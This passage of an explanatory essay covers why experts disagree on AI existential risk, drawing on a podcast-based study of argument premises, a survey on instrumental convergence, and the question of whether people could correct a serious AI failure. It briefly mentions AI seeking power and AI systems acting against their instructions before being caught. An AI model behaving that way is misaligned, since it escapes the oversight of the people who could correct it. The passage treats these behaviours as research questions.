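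Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the source of such disagreements in 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast, on which many leading AI researchers and executives have appeared. They used language models to break down what each guest said about the risks of AI into premises, then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments to identify the disagreements that didn't follow from another disagreement. On existential risk, 40% of these were about what causes what, 26% about what will happen, 19% about present facts and 11% about values.

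In one example, LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy agree that extinction would be unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and good AI systems to help people recover from failures. Yampolskiy thinks there may be no second chance. They disagree mostly about whether people could correct a serious failure, as do Carlsmith and the superforecasters.

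The percentages are less reliable than they look, because language models did the sorting and podcast guests aren't a random sample of experts. But the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week study also found that the two sides disagreed mainly about their forecasts and how AI would behave, rather than about moral values.

Some people may not know the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, Bostrom's main reason for expecting AI to seek power. The experts fell into two groups, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and one that saw it as an agent they might not. Unfamiliarity could explain part of the disagreement among AI researchers in general, but it can't explain much of it among the sceptics who had just spent 80 hours on the subject.

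Optimists on the podcast also often argued that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near future. Measurements of how compute affects AI's abilities can help settle that dispute, which concerns Carlsmith's first premise, but they can't settle the dispute over his fifth. For the fifth premise, it would be more useful to know how often developers catch AI systems acting against their instructions, how much damage the systems do before they are caught, and whether people get better or worse at stopping them as the systems improve.
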